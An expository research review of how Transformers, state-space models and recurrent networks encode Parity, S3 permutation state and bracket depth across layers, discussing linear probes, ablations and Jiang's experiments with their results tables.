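# What explains which task structures sequence models encode in which layers

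## The question, the tasks and the tools

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in a string of tokens, such as words, characters or the digits 0 and 1, and produces an output at each position. The language models behind chatbots are sequence models, as are the small networks that researchers train on artificial puzzles to find out how the large ones might work. A sequence model is made of a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of vectors, one per token, and computes a new list of the same length for the layer above. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write it as h_(t,l), where t is the position and l is the layer. A string of 40 tokens in a four-layer model therefore gives 160 hidden states.

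Many tasks require a model to track a quantity that no single token shows, such as how many brackets are still open or whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Researchers can test whether a simple classifier can read such a quantity from the hidden states at each layer. The layer where it becomes readable depends on the quantity, even between networks of the same design and size. For example, the number of open brackets may be readable after the first layer, while whether the count of 1s is odd is readable only after the last. How hard the two tasks are for a person gives no reason to expect this difference, and researchers disagree about its cause.

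### Three families of model

Most current language models are Transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation is attention. At each position, an attention layer computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position available to it. It then averages the value vectors from those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely. A small network then processes each position separately. In a model that predicts each token from the ones before it, a mask blocks attention to later positions, so the hidden state at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. Averaging ignores order, so the original design adds a code for the position to each token's vector before the first layer.

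Recurrent networks are older than transformers. A recurrent layer keeps a memory vector and updates it after every token, using only the previous memory and the new input. The best-known version is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Vaswani and colleagues moved away from recurrence because a recurrent layer needs n sequential steps to process n tokens, whereas attention connects all positions at once.

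State-space models are an attempt to have both the running memory and the speed. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe their layers as simplified recurrent layers. If m_t is the memory after token x_t, the update is

m_t = A(x_t) m_(t−1) + b(x_t),

where A is a matrix and b a vector. No nonlinear function stands between one memory and the next, so a long run of updates collapses into a single update of the same form, and the hardware can work on all positions in parallel. Earlier state-space models applied the same A to every token. In Mamba, the model that Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced, the update depends on the current token, which lets the layer keep some inputs and let others fade. Gu and Dao put the contrast with the Transformer in terms of compression: attention stores the whole context and compresses none of it,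 while a recurrent or state-space layer has to squeeze the context into a memory of fixed size.

These architectural differences affect which layers can encode a quantity. Each recurrent layer processes the whole string in order, so even the first could in principle hold the running result at every position. In a Transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, once per layer. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, point out that a Transformer could copy the recurrent method by carrying out the t-th update in the t-th layer, but this would take as many layers as there are tokens, and real Transformers have far fewer. A Transformer that solves such a task on strings of useful length must therefore use its layers differently.

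### Three tasks worked by hand

Merrill and colleagues informally define state tracking as the problem of working out what state a world is in after a sequence of updates given in a text. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) uses a short program as an example. The program sets x, y and z to 0, 1 and 2, then swaps x and y, then y and z, then x and y again. No single line states the final value of x, but following the swaps takes the triple from (0, 1, 2) to (1, 0, 2) to (1, 2, 0) to (2, 1, 0), so x ends up as 2.

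In symbols, a state s changes with each token x according to a fixed rule g:

s_t = g(s_(t−1), x_t).

The new state, s_t, depends only on the old state and the current token. A task of this form is called a prefix update because s_t summarizes everything that matters about the prefix, the part of the string read so far. In *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, Jiang (2026) uses this rule to sort tasks, and the study's three tasks recur throughout the literature.

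Parity is the simplest task. The tokens are 0 and 1, and at every position the model must output whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Merrill and colleagues compare it to a light switch, where a 1 flips the switch and a 0 leaves it alone. For the string 1 0 1 1 0, the answers are odd, odd, even, odd, odd. Shuffling the string can change earlier answers but not the last one, because that depends only on the total number of 1s.

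The second task uses a group. A group is a set of operations where chaining any two gives another operation in the set, (ab)c always equals a(bc), one operation does nothing, and every operation has an inverse that reverses it. The group is commutative, or abelian, if ab = ba for every pair. Parity comes from a commutative group with two operations, "flip" and "do nothing". Any group gives a prefix-update task in the same way, with its operations as the tokens and the product of the operations so far as the state.

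S3 is the group of the six rearrangements of three objects, the smallest group that is not commutative. Jiang builds the task from two kinds of token. With the objects A, B and C in a row, "swap" exchanges the objects in the first two places, and "rotate" moves every object one place to the right and the last to the front. Swap followed by rotate takes ABC to BAC and then to CBA. Rotate followed by swap takes ABC to CAB and then to ACB. The two strings contain the same tokens but end in different states. The same is true of a longer pair. The string swap, rotate, rotate, swap ends at CAB, while swap, swap, rotate, rotate ends at BCA.

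Without knowing the order of the factors, one can in general determine only the parity of a product in S3. Parity is whether the arrangement is an odd or even number of swaps away from ABC. CBA and ACB are odd, while CAB and BCA are even because a rotation takes two swaps. Knowing the parity narrows the six possible arrangements to three. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) treat this kind of order-independent information under the name of abelianization.

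In the group tasks, Jiang allows only the two moves above as tokens, while Zhang and Li, in most of their runs, draw each token at random from the whole group. Both write products from left to right, in the order the model reads the tokens.

The third task uses brackets. Dyck-k is the set of correctly nested strings with k types of bracket, so Dyck-2 might use round and square ones. We can check the nesting with a stack. Each opening bracket goes on top, and each closing bracket removes the bracket on top, which must be of the same type. For the string ( [ ] ), the stack changes as follows.

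| Token | Open brackets, oldest first | Number open |
|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | 1 |
| [ | ( [ | 2 |
| ] | ( | 1 |
| ( | ( ( | 2 |
| ) | ( | 1 |
| ) | none | 0 |

The middle column gives the stack contents, and the last column gives the stack size, or nesting depth. The size is 2 after both the second and fourth tokens, but the contents differ, so the only closing bracket allowed next is square after the second token and round after the fourth. In Jiang's main version of the task, the model has to report the size. The strings never have more than ten brackets open at once, so there are eleven possible answers, from 0 to 10.

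The update rule g would also cover brackets if s_t were the entire stack. But a stack is a list that grows with the nesting and can be read only from the top, whereas the state for parity has two possible values and the state for S3 has six, however long the string. Capping the depth makes the number of possible stacks finite, but a stack of up to ten brackets of two types still has 2,047 possible contents.

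### Reading a layer

The standard tool for finding a quantity in a hidden state is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio developed on image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Researchers freeze the trained model, run it on many inputs, and record the hidden state at one layer and the correct value of the quantity for each input. They then train a linear classifier to predict the value from the hidden state. The classifier learns a matrix W and a vector b, computes scores Wh + b from the hidden state h, and turns the scores into probabilities. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed throughout a system to take readings without disturbing it.

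The probe's accuracy on fresh strings measures how well the quantity can be read from that layer. Repeating the procedure at every layer gives the quantity's layerwise profile.

Raw accuracies are awkward to compare between tasks, because a blind guess is right half the time on Parity and one time in six on S3. Jiang therefore reports chance-corrected accuracy,

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

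which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. Suppose that a probe gets 80% right in some layer on each of the three tasks. On Parity this becomes (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. On S3, with chance at 1/6, it becomes 0.76, and on Dyck-2, with eleven depths and chance at 1/11, it becomes 0.78. So the same raw figure is a noticeably weaker result on Parity.

The correction is rough for brackets because it treats the eleven depths as equally likely. A string that starts and ends with nothing open spends little time at depth ten and has to be shallow near both ends. Jiang found that guessing from position in the string alone is right 24% of the time on Dyck-2, which is 0.17 on the corrected scale instead of 0. On S3, guessing this way is almost no better than one in six. A low but positive score in an early layer is therefore weaker evidence of encoding for bracket depth than for the other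 two tasks.

Low probe accuracy in layer 1 can mean that the information is present in a form the probe cannot easily read, or, for a single position in a string, that information about earlier tokens has not reached that position yet. Alain and Bengio found that probes became more accurate with depth in an image classifier, even though a later layer as a whole cannot contain information about the input that earlier layers have lost. Their explanation is that layers reshape information into a more convenient form, so a probe's accuracy depends on the form of the information as well as on whether it is present. A model usually computes its output by a linear map from the last layer, so if it solves its task, the quantity it has to report must be readable there. The informative part of the profile is how early that quantity becomes readable.

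High probe accuracy can also mislead. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training, when the weights were still random. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and related problems and recommends comparing results with baselines, such as an untrained copy of the model or a probe fitted to scrambled labels, which can succeed only by memorising. The more serious limit in Belinkov's review is that a probe finds a correlation, so it may recover a quantity that the model doesn't use.

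To test whether a model uses the quantity a probe reads, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs. In single-direction ablation, they subtract the hidden state's component along the probe's direction, the unit vector w, giving h′ = h − (h·w)w, and measure how far the model's accuracy on its task falls. Since a model can store the same quantity along several directions, a more thorough variant called subspace erasure repeatedly fits a new probe and subtracts the component along its direction until no linear probe can read the quantity.

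Activation patching copies a hidden state from a run on one string into a run on another, such as one that differs only in its first token, and scores how far the output moves toward the first run's answer. A score near 1 means the copied state was enough to restore that answer, and a score near 0 means it made no difference.

### Five explanations

Two of the explanations concern the kind of task, and Jiang presents them as rivals. The first is commutativity. A layer only has to count when order is irrelevant but has to do more when order matters, so Parity should become readable at one depth and the two order-dependent tasks, S3 and brackets, at another. The second is whether the task needs a prefix update or a stack. Parity and S3 each need only a single running value, so they should become readable in the same layers, and brackets in different ones. Both explanations predict which tasks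 share a profile within one model design, but not specific layer numbers. The shared profile might rise early in a Transformer and late in Mamba, or the reverse.

A third explanation is based on the group's internal structure. Many non-commutative groups are solvable, meaning they break down entirely into commutative pieces, and Shakerinava and colleagues study models in which each layer handles one piece. S3 splits into a two-valued part, the parity of the rearrangement (whether it is odd or even), and a three-valued part, its position in the cycle of rotations. On this view, parity should be readable one layer before the full arrangement.

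The fourth concerns how much of the string a layer has combined. Because (ab)c equals a(bc), a model can multiply neighbouring tokens in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which is called an associative scan. Each layer doubles the span, so a hidden state in layer l covers the last 2^l tokens, and the state after t tokens should first be readable around layer log₂ t. Li and colleagues describe what a probe should then show. With 16 tokens, the state would be correct at 2 positions in the first layer, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and all 16 in the fourth. If the model instead made one update per layer, the number of correct positions would rise by one per layer, and the fourth layer would still be wrong at most of them. In an associative scan, the layer where the state becomes readable depends on the position in the string, not on the choice of group.

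The last factor is the training target. A quantity should become readable in the layers leading up to the output if the model was trained to output it, and it may stay unreadable in every layer if the model learned to output something else about the same strings. Bracket strings suit this comparison because researchers can train one model to output the stack size and another to output the type of the topmost bracket, then probe both for the type.

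Several of these accounts could be true together. A Transformer might break S3 into pieces and also double its span with each layer, and the training target could override either. Commutativity and the prefix-update account are harder to reconcile, so the experiments include S3, a non-commutative group, to help distinguish them. Parity and brackets alone are not enough, because Parity is commutative and needs one running value, whereas nested brackets depend on order and call for a stack. Either account could therefore explain any difference between their profiles. S3 depends on order, as brackets do, but needs only one running value, as Parity does. A profile like that of brackets would support commutativity, and one like that of Parity would support the prefix-update account.

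S3 also has six states where Parity has two, so a difference between their profiles might come from the number of states alone. Merrill and colleagues controlled for this in their experiments by choosing three groups with exactly 60 elements each: addition modulo 60, which is commutative; a group that is not commutative but breaks down into commutative pieces; and the group of even rearrangements of five objects, which does not break down at all. For S3, the corresponding control would be addition modulo 6, which has the same number of states but ignores order. Changing the group cannot test the influence of the training target, however, because that requires keeping the strings the same while changing the question put to the model.

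## Parity, permutations and bracket depth in five architectures

Researchers often compare layerwise measurements by model family. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025), for example, does this for 21 pretrained models. If a layerwise profile is a trait of the architecture, it should stay roughly the same when the task changes. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tests this by probing every layer of five architectures that each learned Parity, S3 and Dyck-2. Jiang first published the study in May 2026 as *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, and the reversal in that title concerns both tasks and architectures.

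### The experiment

All five models have four layers and hidden states of width 128. Two are recurrent networks, the LSTM and a simpler relative, the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Two are state-space models, Mamba and its successor Mamba-2, and the fifth is a Transformer. The Transformer and the state-space models have about 830,000 parameters each. The LSTM has about 530,000 and the GRU about 398,000, so Jiang also trained wider versions of these two that match the others in parameter count.

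For each task, the models trained on 50,000 strings of 40 tokens and had to give an answer at every position. In the S3 strings, each token was a swap or a rotation with equal probability. The bracket strings came from a random walk that opened a bracket with probability 0.55 and closed one with probability 0.45, always leaving enough positions to close every open bracket. Jiang trained each model from four random seeds, since the same network can reach different solutions from different starting points, and tested it on 5,000 strings at each of five lengths from 40 to 120.

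Each layer had a single linear probe for all string positions, fitted on four-fifths of the strings and tested on the rest. Because the probe's score covers every position, a layer that holds the right answer only near the start of the string gets a low but nonzero score. On Parity, for example, a probe that is right at the first four of 40 positions and guesses at the other 36 has a chance-corrected accuracy of 0.10.

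Comparing layers across architectures also requires recording the same vector in each. The Mamba code that Jiang used returns a layer's output in two parts, and the hidden state is their sum. Storing only the second part gives the hidden state from one layer earlier. In a four-layer model, that mistake would shift the profile by a quarter of its length.

### The original argument

The argument began with Parity and bracket depth. On Parity, readings from Mamba and the recurrent networks were weak in the early layers and nearly perfect in the last, whereas the Transformer's improved gradually from layer to layer. On bracket depth, the Transformer's readings were nearly perfect by the first layer, and the other models took longer to get there. Jiang described this as a reversal, since the Transformer was gradual on Parity and the others were gradual on bracket depth.

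Jiang considered two explanations for the change. One was commutativity, and the other was the difference between prefix updates and stack tasks, with bracket depth classed as a stack task.

S3 was the deciding case because it should resemble bracket depth if commutativity explains the pattern, and Parity if the prefix-update account is right. It resembled Parity, with weak readings in the early layers and a strong one in the last layer. Jiang concluded that the cause was the contrast between prefix updates and stacks, not commutativity.

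S3 alone can't establish the second part of that conclusion. If S3 has the same profile as Parity, that would count against commutativity as the explanation, but any property that Parity and S3 share and bracket depth lacks would fit the result as well as the stack account does. One such property is that any token can follow any other in the Parity and S3 training strings, while a bracket string has to stay between zero and ten open brackets and finish at zero.

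### The profiles layer by layer

The revised paper gives the chance-corrected accuracy at every layer, averaged over the four seeds, for all 15 combinations of task and architecture.

| Task | Architecture | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.106 | 0.394 | 0.659 | 0.999 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.107 | 0.211 | 0.454 | 0.997 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 0.114 | 0.229 | 0.431 | 0.999 |
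| Parity | LSTM | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.203 | 1.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 0.428 | 0.516 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| S3 | Transformer | 0.181 | 0.285 | 0.455 | 0.913 |
| S3 | Mamba | 0.166 | 0.303 | 0.555 | 0.996 |
| S3 | Mamba-2 | 0.178 | 0.275 | 0.442 | 0.948 |
| S3 | LSTM | 0.139 | 0.192 | 0.263 | 1.000 |
| S3 | GRU | 0.243 | 0.308 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Dyck-2 depth | Transformer | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
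| Dyck-2 depth | Mamba | 0.811 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Dyck-2 depth | Mamba-2 | 0.829 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Dyck-2 depth | LSTM | 0.732 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Dyck-2 depth | GRU | 0.942 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Scores differ greatly between tasks in every architecture. By the second layer, all five models score 0.998 or more on bracket depth, while their S3 averages are between 0.19 and 0.31. Parity scores are also low at that layer, except in the GRU. The GRU's high Parity averages are due in large part to one seed, which scored perfectly in its first layer, while the other three scored between 0.21 and 0.25 there.

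The S3 readings at the second layer are even weaker evidence of tracking the full arrangement than they look. Li and colleagues point out that a model that tracks only whether the arrangement is odd or even can put a probability of one third on the right answer, which is 0.20 on the corrected scale. Partial information of this kind could account for much of the second-layer readings, as could correct answers at the first few positions.

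S3 therefore resembles Parity more than bracket depth in all five architectures. At the second layer, it is at least 0.69 below bracket depth in each. This is good evidence that commutativity doesn't explain the difference between Parity and bracket depth.

The claimed reversal between architectures is much weaker. On S3, the Transformer goes from 0.285 at the second layer to 0.455 at the third, and Mamba goes from 0.303 to 0.555. Both climb steadily, with Mamba slightly ahead. Mamba-2 is almost indistinguishable from the Transformer until the last layer. If the answer to prefix updates appeared only at the end in state-space models but built up gradually in Transformers, these rows should differ.

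On Parity, the third-layer averages differ in the direction Jiang described, with the Transformer at 0.659 and Mamba at 0.454. But the four Transformer seeds range from 0.266 to 0.951, so one is well below Mamba's average and another has almost finished the task a layer early. The difference between the averages is only about 1.3 times its standard error at the third layer and about twice its standard error at the second, which is still inconclusive with four runs on each side. Jiang acknowledges the spread and describes the reversal as an effect on the averages.

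On average, the Transformer is ahead of Mamba in the middle layers on parity and in the first layer on bracket depth, so even taken at face value, the averages do not show the two architectures switching order between tasks. Both encode bracket depth in earlier layers than parity. On bracket depth, the Transformer is nearly perfect after one layer and Mamba after two, so the "gradual" build-up in Mamba lasts a single layer.

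The LSTM best fits a late profile. Its third layer scores 0.203 on Parity and 0.263 on S3, and its fourth is perfect on both. The GRU is also recurrent, but its third layer averages 0.841 on S3, with a standard deviation of 0.319 across seeds, and its first-layer score on bracket depth is closer to the Transformer's than to the LSTM's. As Jiang also notes, whether a model uses recurrence or attention does not determine its profile.

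Jiang also followed one seed of Mamba and one of the Transformer during training. On Parity, Mamba's last layer went from below 60% to above 99% raw accuracy in about 1,500 training steps, while the Transformer's layers improved over many thousands. On brackets, the Transformer was almost perfect at the first checkpoint, after 195 steps, while Mamba's layers became readable one after another. Given how much the Transformer seeds differ on Parity, another seed might well have looked different.

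### Checks on the probe

As a baseline, Jiang trained control probes on shuffled labels, giving each string the complete label sequence of another string. A control probe could therefore still learn which depths are common at which positions, but the labels were unrelated to the string's own tokens.

On all three tasks, the controls' average accuracy stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of the accuracy from guessing by position, and it did not change systematically from layer to layer. The differences between layers in the table therefore come from the models and not from the probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels.

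Selectivity is the real probe's accuracy minus the control's. *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of Transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, counts a state as decodable where its selectivity is at least 0.5. Judged by average selectivity, bracket depth meets that threshold from the first layer in all five of Jiang's architectures. S3 meets it only in the last layer, except in the GRU, where it does so from the third layer. The threshold is not useful for Parity, because guessing gives 50% accuracy, so even a perfect probe has a selectivity of only 0.5.

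Jiang also repeated the measurements with a small neural network in place of the linear classifier, to catch information that a linear probe misses. This improved accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers where each quantity becomes readable, but by more at earlier layers. In Mamba's first layer, the nonlinear probe read bracket depth about 6 points more accurately than the linear one, which would close roughly a third of the gap to the Transformer. Part of Mamba's apparent delay on brackets therefore arises because its first layer encodes some information about depth in a form that a linear probe can't read.

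The number of possible answers cannot explain the main result in any simple way either, because the task with the most answers becomes readable first. Later runs on Mamba support this. Jiang trained it on prefix updates with two, three, four and five states and measured the area under each chance-corrected profile, which is larger when a quantity becomes readable earlier. The areas were 0.326, 0.236, 0.242 and 0.382, so the area neither rose nor fell steadily as states were added.

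### Longer strings

Jiang also tested the trained models on strings of 120 tokens, three times the training length. The figures are raw accuracy on the task, without a probe.

| Architecture | Parity | S3 | Dyck-2 depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.6% |
| Mamba | 77.3% | 48.2% | 52.4% |
| Transformer | 66.6% | 42.1% | 37.4% |

On longer strings, the architectures rank in the same order on all three tasks, with the LSTM best and the Transformer worst. The Transformer encodes bracket depth almost perfectly in its first layer but still does worst on long bracket strings, so how early a model encodes a quantity is a poor guide to how well its solution extends to longer strings.

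The Transformer's chance-corrected scores are 0.33, 0.31 and 0.31. If the scores count all positions equally, a model that answered correctly up to position 40 of 120 and guessed after that would score about one third. The Transformer therefore seems to have learned almost nothing that carries past the training length. One possible reason is that it learns a separate code for each position, and training on strings of 40 tokens doesn't cover the codes for later positions.

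Jiang tested two other position encodings, ALiBi and RoPE, on Parity and brackets, as well as a Transformer with an added gate and recurrent networks of matched size. The position encodings did not remove the gap, and none of the controls changed the ranking. Adding a normalization step after attention, a remedy others had proposed, lowered the Transformer's score on brackets from 37.4% to 33.8%, and the Transformer learned Parity with only two of the four seeds.

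The ranking agrees with other work on permutations. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned permutation composition into next-token prediction by writing it as code, with print statements that reveal part of the state along the way. Linear recurrent networks that can track state did well, while Transformers still failed. In a version where the state changes are partly random, linear recurrent networks could do worse than nonlinear ones.

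Jiang also varied the number of bracket types. Mamba's lead over the Transformer at length 120 was 15.0 points with two types, 14.8 with three and 15.2 with four. Jiang took this to mean that the obstacle is length rather than the variety of brackets. But the task's design nearly guarantees that variety won't matter, because the model only has to report how many brackets are open, regardless of type.

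### Removing Mamba's short convolution

A Mamba layer combines tokens through its running memory and a short convolution. Before each memory update, the convolution mixes the vector at the current position with those at the three positions before it. To find out how much this mixing matters, Jiang trained versions of Mamba whose convolution covers only the current position, so that only the running memory can combine tokens. This removes about half a percent of the parameters. Mamba's standard fast code cannot run without the convolution, so Jiang ran both the standard and modified versions on the same slower code.

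Removing the convolution lowered accuracy by 12.64 percentage points on S3 and by 6.83 on Parity. On bracket depth, accuracy rose by 4.04 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each version had four seeds per task, except the complete model, which had eight on bracket depth.

These are differences in accuracy on the long strings. With its convolution, this version of Mamba scored 75.4% on Parity at length 120. Removing the convolution lowers that by 6.83 points to about 68.5%, barely above the Transformer's score. The convolution therefore accounts for most of Mamba's advantage over the Transformer at that length.

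Earlier work had found that the convolution is essential for some tasks. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, tested associative recall, in which the model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys and has to supply that key's value. Mamba failed without the convolution and began to succeed once the convolution covered two positions, enough to connect a value to the key just before it. In a variant where a key and its value need not be adjacent, Mamba could learn the task without the convolution.

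In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), removing the convolution from a one-layer Mamba cut its accuracy on ordinary recall from 1.00 to 0.06. The string contained 16 values, so picking one at random would give the same accuracy. The model still had the values but could no longer match them to their keys.

Jiang similarly interprets the results on the three state-tracking tasks as showing that the convolution helps most where the order of neighbouring tokens matters. The S3 result and the small effect on bracket depth fit this interpretation. Parity fits less well because the order of its tokens never affects the answer. The convolution may help there by combining a few bits before the memory update, but the experiment does not test that. The experiment also does not explain the layerwise profile, since Jiang measured the convolution's effect on accuracy on long strings, not which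 layer encodes the state.

### Pretrained language models

It is hard to tell a gradual profile from an abrupt one in a model with only four layers, so Jiang repeated the probing on two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M (a Transformer with 12 layers) and Mamba-130M (24 layers). Both have hidden states of width 768. Jiang replaced their input and output layers with new ones for each formal task and fine-tuned each model from four seeds.

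The pattern is similar to that in the small models. On Parity, Mamba's readings stay low for most of its depth and rise near the end, while Pythia's improve throughout. On bracket depth, Pythia's readings rise within the first few layers and are near their maximum from the seventh layer on, while Mamba's rise more slowly.

Jiang treats a quantity as first readable at the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best. For Parity, this was between layers 10 and 12 in Pythia, depending on the seed, and at layer 23 or 24 in Mamba. For bracket depth, it was between layers 7 and 11 in Pythia and between layers 21 and 24 in Mamba. As a fraction of total depth, this layer again tends to be earlier in Pythia on both tasks, so the order of the two architectures does not reverse between tasks in the larger models either.

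The S3 results are of little help at this scale. Even in the last layer, the probe identified the arrangement with only 63.0% accuracy in Pythia and 78.7% in Mamba, compared with 97% or more for Parity and bracket depth. Only the comparison between Parity and bracket depth is therefore reliable, and it cannot separate commutativity from the prefix-update account, so the case against commutativity rests on the small models.

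Jiang also tested predictions of how many brackets were open at each token in real Python functions. The labels came from a plain scan of the text that also counted brackets inside comments and quoted strings. Pythia came within one point of its best accuracy 55% of the way through its layers, and Mamba 83% of the way. The absolute accuracies mean little because most code is shallowly nested, and a probe at the input layer already scored 85.9% in Pythia and 81.6% in Mamba. But Pythia also reached this point earlier than Mamba on artificial bracket strings, so the order does not depend on how Jiang generated those strings.

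Two larger models gave a similar result for brackets without any fine-tuning. The probe read bracket depth best at layer 3 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B, with 73% accuracy, and about halfway up in Mamba-1.4B, with 76%. Probe accuracy never exceeded 57% on Parity or 28% on S3 at any layer of either model, so the probe found little of either state. The experiment used two seeds.

In the revised paper, Jiang withdrew the explanation based on prefix updates and stacks because bracket depth is itself a prefix update. Jiang kept the observation that the layerwise profile changes with the task.

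## Why bracket depth does not test for a stack

The weak point of the withdrawn explanation was the bracket task. The models had to report nesting depth, and depth follows a rule much like Parity's. If d_t is the depth after token t, then

d_t = d_(t−1) + 1 if the token opens a bracket, and d_t = d_(t−1) − 1 if it closes one.

The new bracket depth depends only on the old depth and the current token, so depth is a prefix update. Jiang checked this rule against the strings used in the study and found no exceptions in 17,844 positions. All three tasks are therefore prefix updates, so the distinction between prefix updates and stacks cannot explain why one of them has a different profile.

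A model that follows this rule doesn't need a stack. The prefixes "([" and "[(" require different stacks, but both have depth 2, so a model that stores only the depth gives the right answer for both.

### How one layer can count brackets

Every string starts with no open brackets, so the depth at any position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A Transformer can compute this depth, divided by the position, in a single attention layer. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives an explicit construction. Every opening bracket has the value +1 and every closing bracket −1, and attention gives equal weight to all tokens up to and including the current one. The output at position t is then the average of these values, d_t / t, where d_t is the depth at t. For the string ( [ ] ( the depths are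 1, 2, 1 and 2, so the outputs are 1, 1, 1/3 and 1/2.

| Token | Value | Average so far | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| [ | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| ] | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| ( | +1 | 1/2 | 2 |

The average is 1 after the first token and again after the second, although the depth has changed, so the model still has to undo the division by t. In the construction by Yao and colleagues, the small network that follows attention undoes it with layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a fixed size. If D is the maximum depth, the vector with entries (D + 2 − d_t)/t and d_t/t points in a direction that depends on the depth but not on t. Rescaling this vector removes t, so each depth has its own vector by the end of the first layer.

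Jiang's trained Transformer seems to do something similar. In its first layer, each of the four attention heads puts about 22% of its attention on brackets that are still open. The heads differ by only 0.003 on average, so no head specializes in brackets. Jiang describes the pattern as nearly uniform averaging with some preference for recent tokens, after which the small network extracts the depth. This fits the finding that depth can be read almost perfectly after one layer.

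*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) studies Transformers that round their numbers to fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. It proves that such a Transformer with k layers can recognize exactly the languages definable by formulas whose counting operations are nested at most k deep. Computing bracket depth takes one level of counting. Checking that a string with one bracket type is correctly nested takes two, because the formula must count the brackets up to each position and then count the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) divides the work the same way in a two-layer construction, where the first layer computes the running balance and marks errors, and the second adds up the errors.

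Yang and colleagues also trained Transformers without positional encodings to recognize strings made of a fixed number of alternating blocks, such as some a's, then some b's, then some a's. Their theory predicts that one layer can handle three blocks but not four, two layers can handle four but not five, and so on. One-layer models scored 100% on three blocks and 22% on four. Two-layer models scored 100% on four and 51% on five. The theory predicts trained behaviour fairly well, at least for this family of tasks.

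Parity also depends only on a count, so the ease of counting cannot fully explain why depth is readable early. Depth rises steadily as opening brackets outnumber closing ones, and a linear classifier can divide a line into eleven consecutive stretches, one for each depth. Parity changes with every additional 1. After 40 tokens, 20 ones means even, 21 means odd and 22 means even again, but a linear classifier with two classes can divide a line only once. The network must therefore transform the count nonlinearly before a linear probe can read parity. Easy counting makes a quantity readable early only if that quantity is close to linear in the counts, as depth is.

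### Commutativity fails for a different reason

Jiang's revised paper still uses S3 to reject commutativity. The original argument assumed that the bracket task, like S3, depends on order. The depth formula contradicts that assumption, though Jiang does not spell this out. Depth is a running sum of whole numbers, and addition is commutative, so any two valid prefixes with the same tokens have the same depth, whatever order the tokens are in.

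Parity and bracket depth both ignore order, but their profiles are very different, and S3, which depends on order, resembles one of them. If commutativity determined the profile, Parity and depth would resemble each other and S3 would differ from both. So commutativity still doesn't explain the profiles, but the decisive comparison is between Parity and depth rather than S3 and depth.

Order-independence might still be necessary, though not sufficient, for a quantity to become readable in the first layer. The three tasks do not rule this out, because the only quantity readable that early is order-independent.

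### Training on the contents of the stack

To study stacks, researchers have to give the model a task that requires one. Jiang gave all the models the same Dyck-2 strings and changed only the training target. He trained one group to output the type of the topmost open bracket, which is part of the stack's contents, and another to output the depth. He then probed both groups for the topmost type.

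The probe used only positions where a closing bracket has just removed the top of the stack and exposed a bracket that opened at least eight tokens earlier. The current token does not reveal the exposed bracket's type at these positions, and a probe given only that token was right 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. A probe given only token counts was right 75.5% of the time, because the counts can reveal the type. For example, if every round bracket so far has closed, only square ones can still be open.

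Jiang therefore built a test set that matches strings with different answers on the count of every token type and on the last four tokens. For example, "([()()()()" and "[(()()()()" contain the same tokens in the same numbers and end the same way, but the exposed bracket is square in the first and round in the second. On this set, a classifier that uses the counts, the last four tokens or both scores exactly 0.500, which is chance. The table gives the hidden-state probe's accuracy on the same set, averaged over four seeds.

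| Training target | Architecture | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of top bracket | Transformer | 0.530 | 0.728 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Type of top bracket | Mamba | 0.573 | 0.630 | 0.804 | 1.000 |
| Exact depth | Transformer | 0.498 | 0.545 | 0.543 | 0.542 |
| Exact depth | Mamba | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| Depth in two classes | Transformer | 0.500 | 0.547 | 0.560 | 0.572 |
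| Depth in two classes | Mamba | 0.535 | 0.529 | 0.548 | 0.525 |

A model trained on the top bracket is expected to score high in the last layer, so the third layer is more informative. In that layer, the Transformer scores 0.961 and Mamba 0.804 when the target is the type of the top bracket. The scores fall to between 0.50 and 0.56 when the target is depth. The number of classes does not explain the gap, because the two-class version of depth has as many possible answers as the bracket type.

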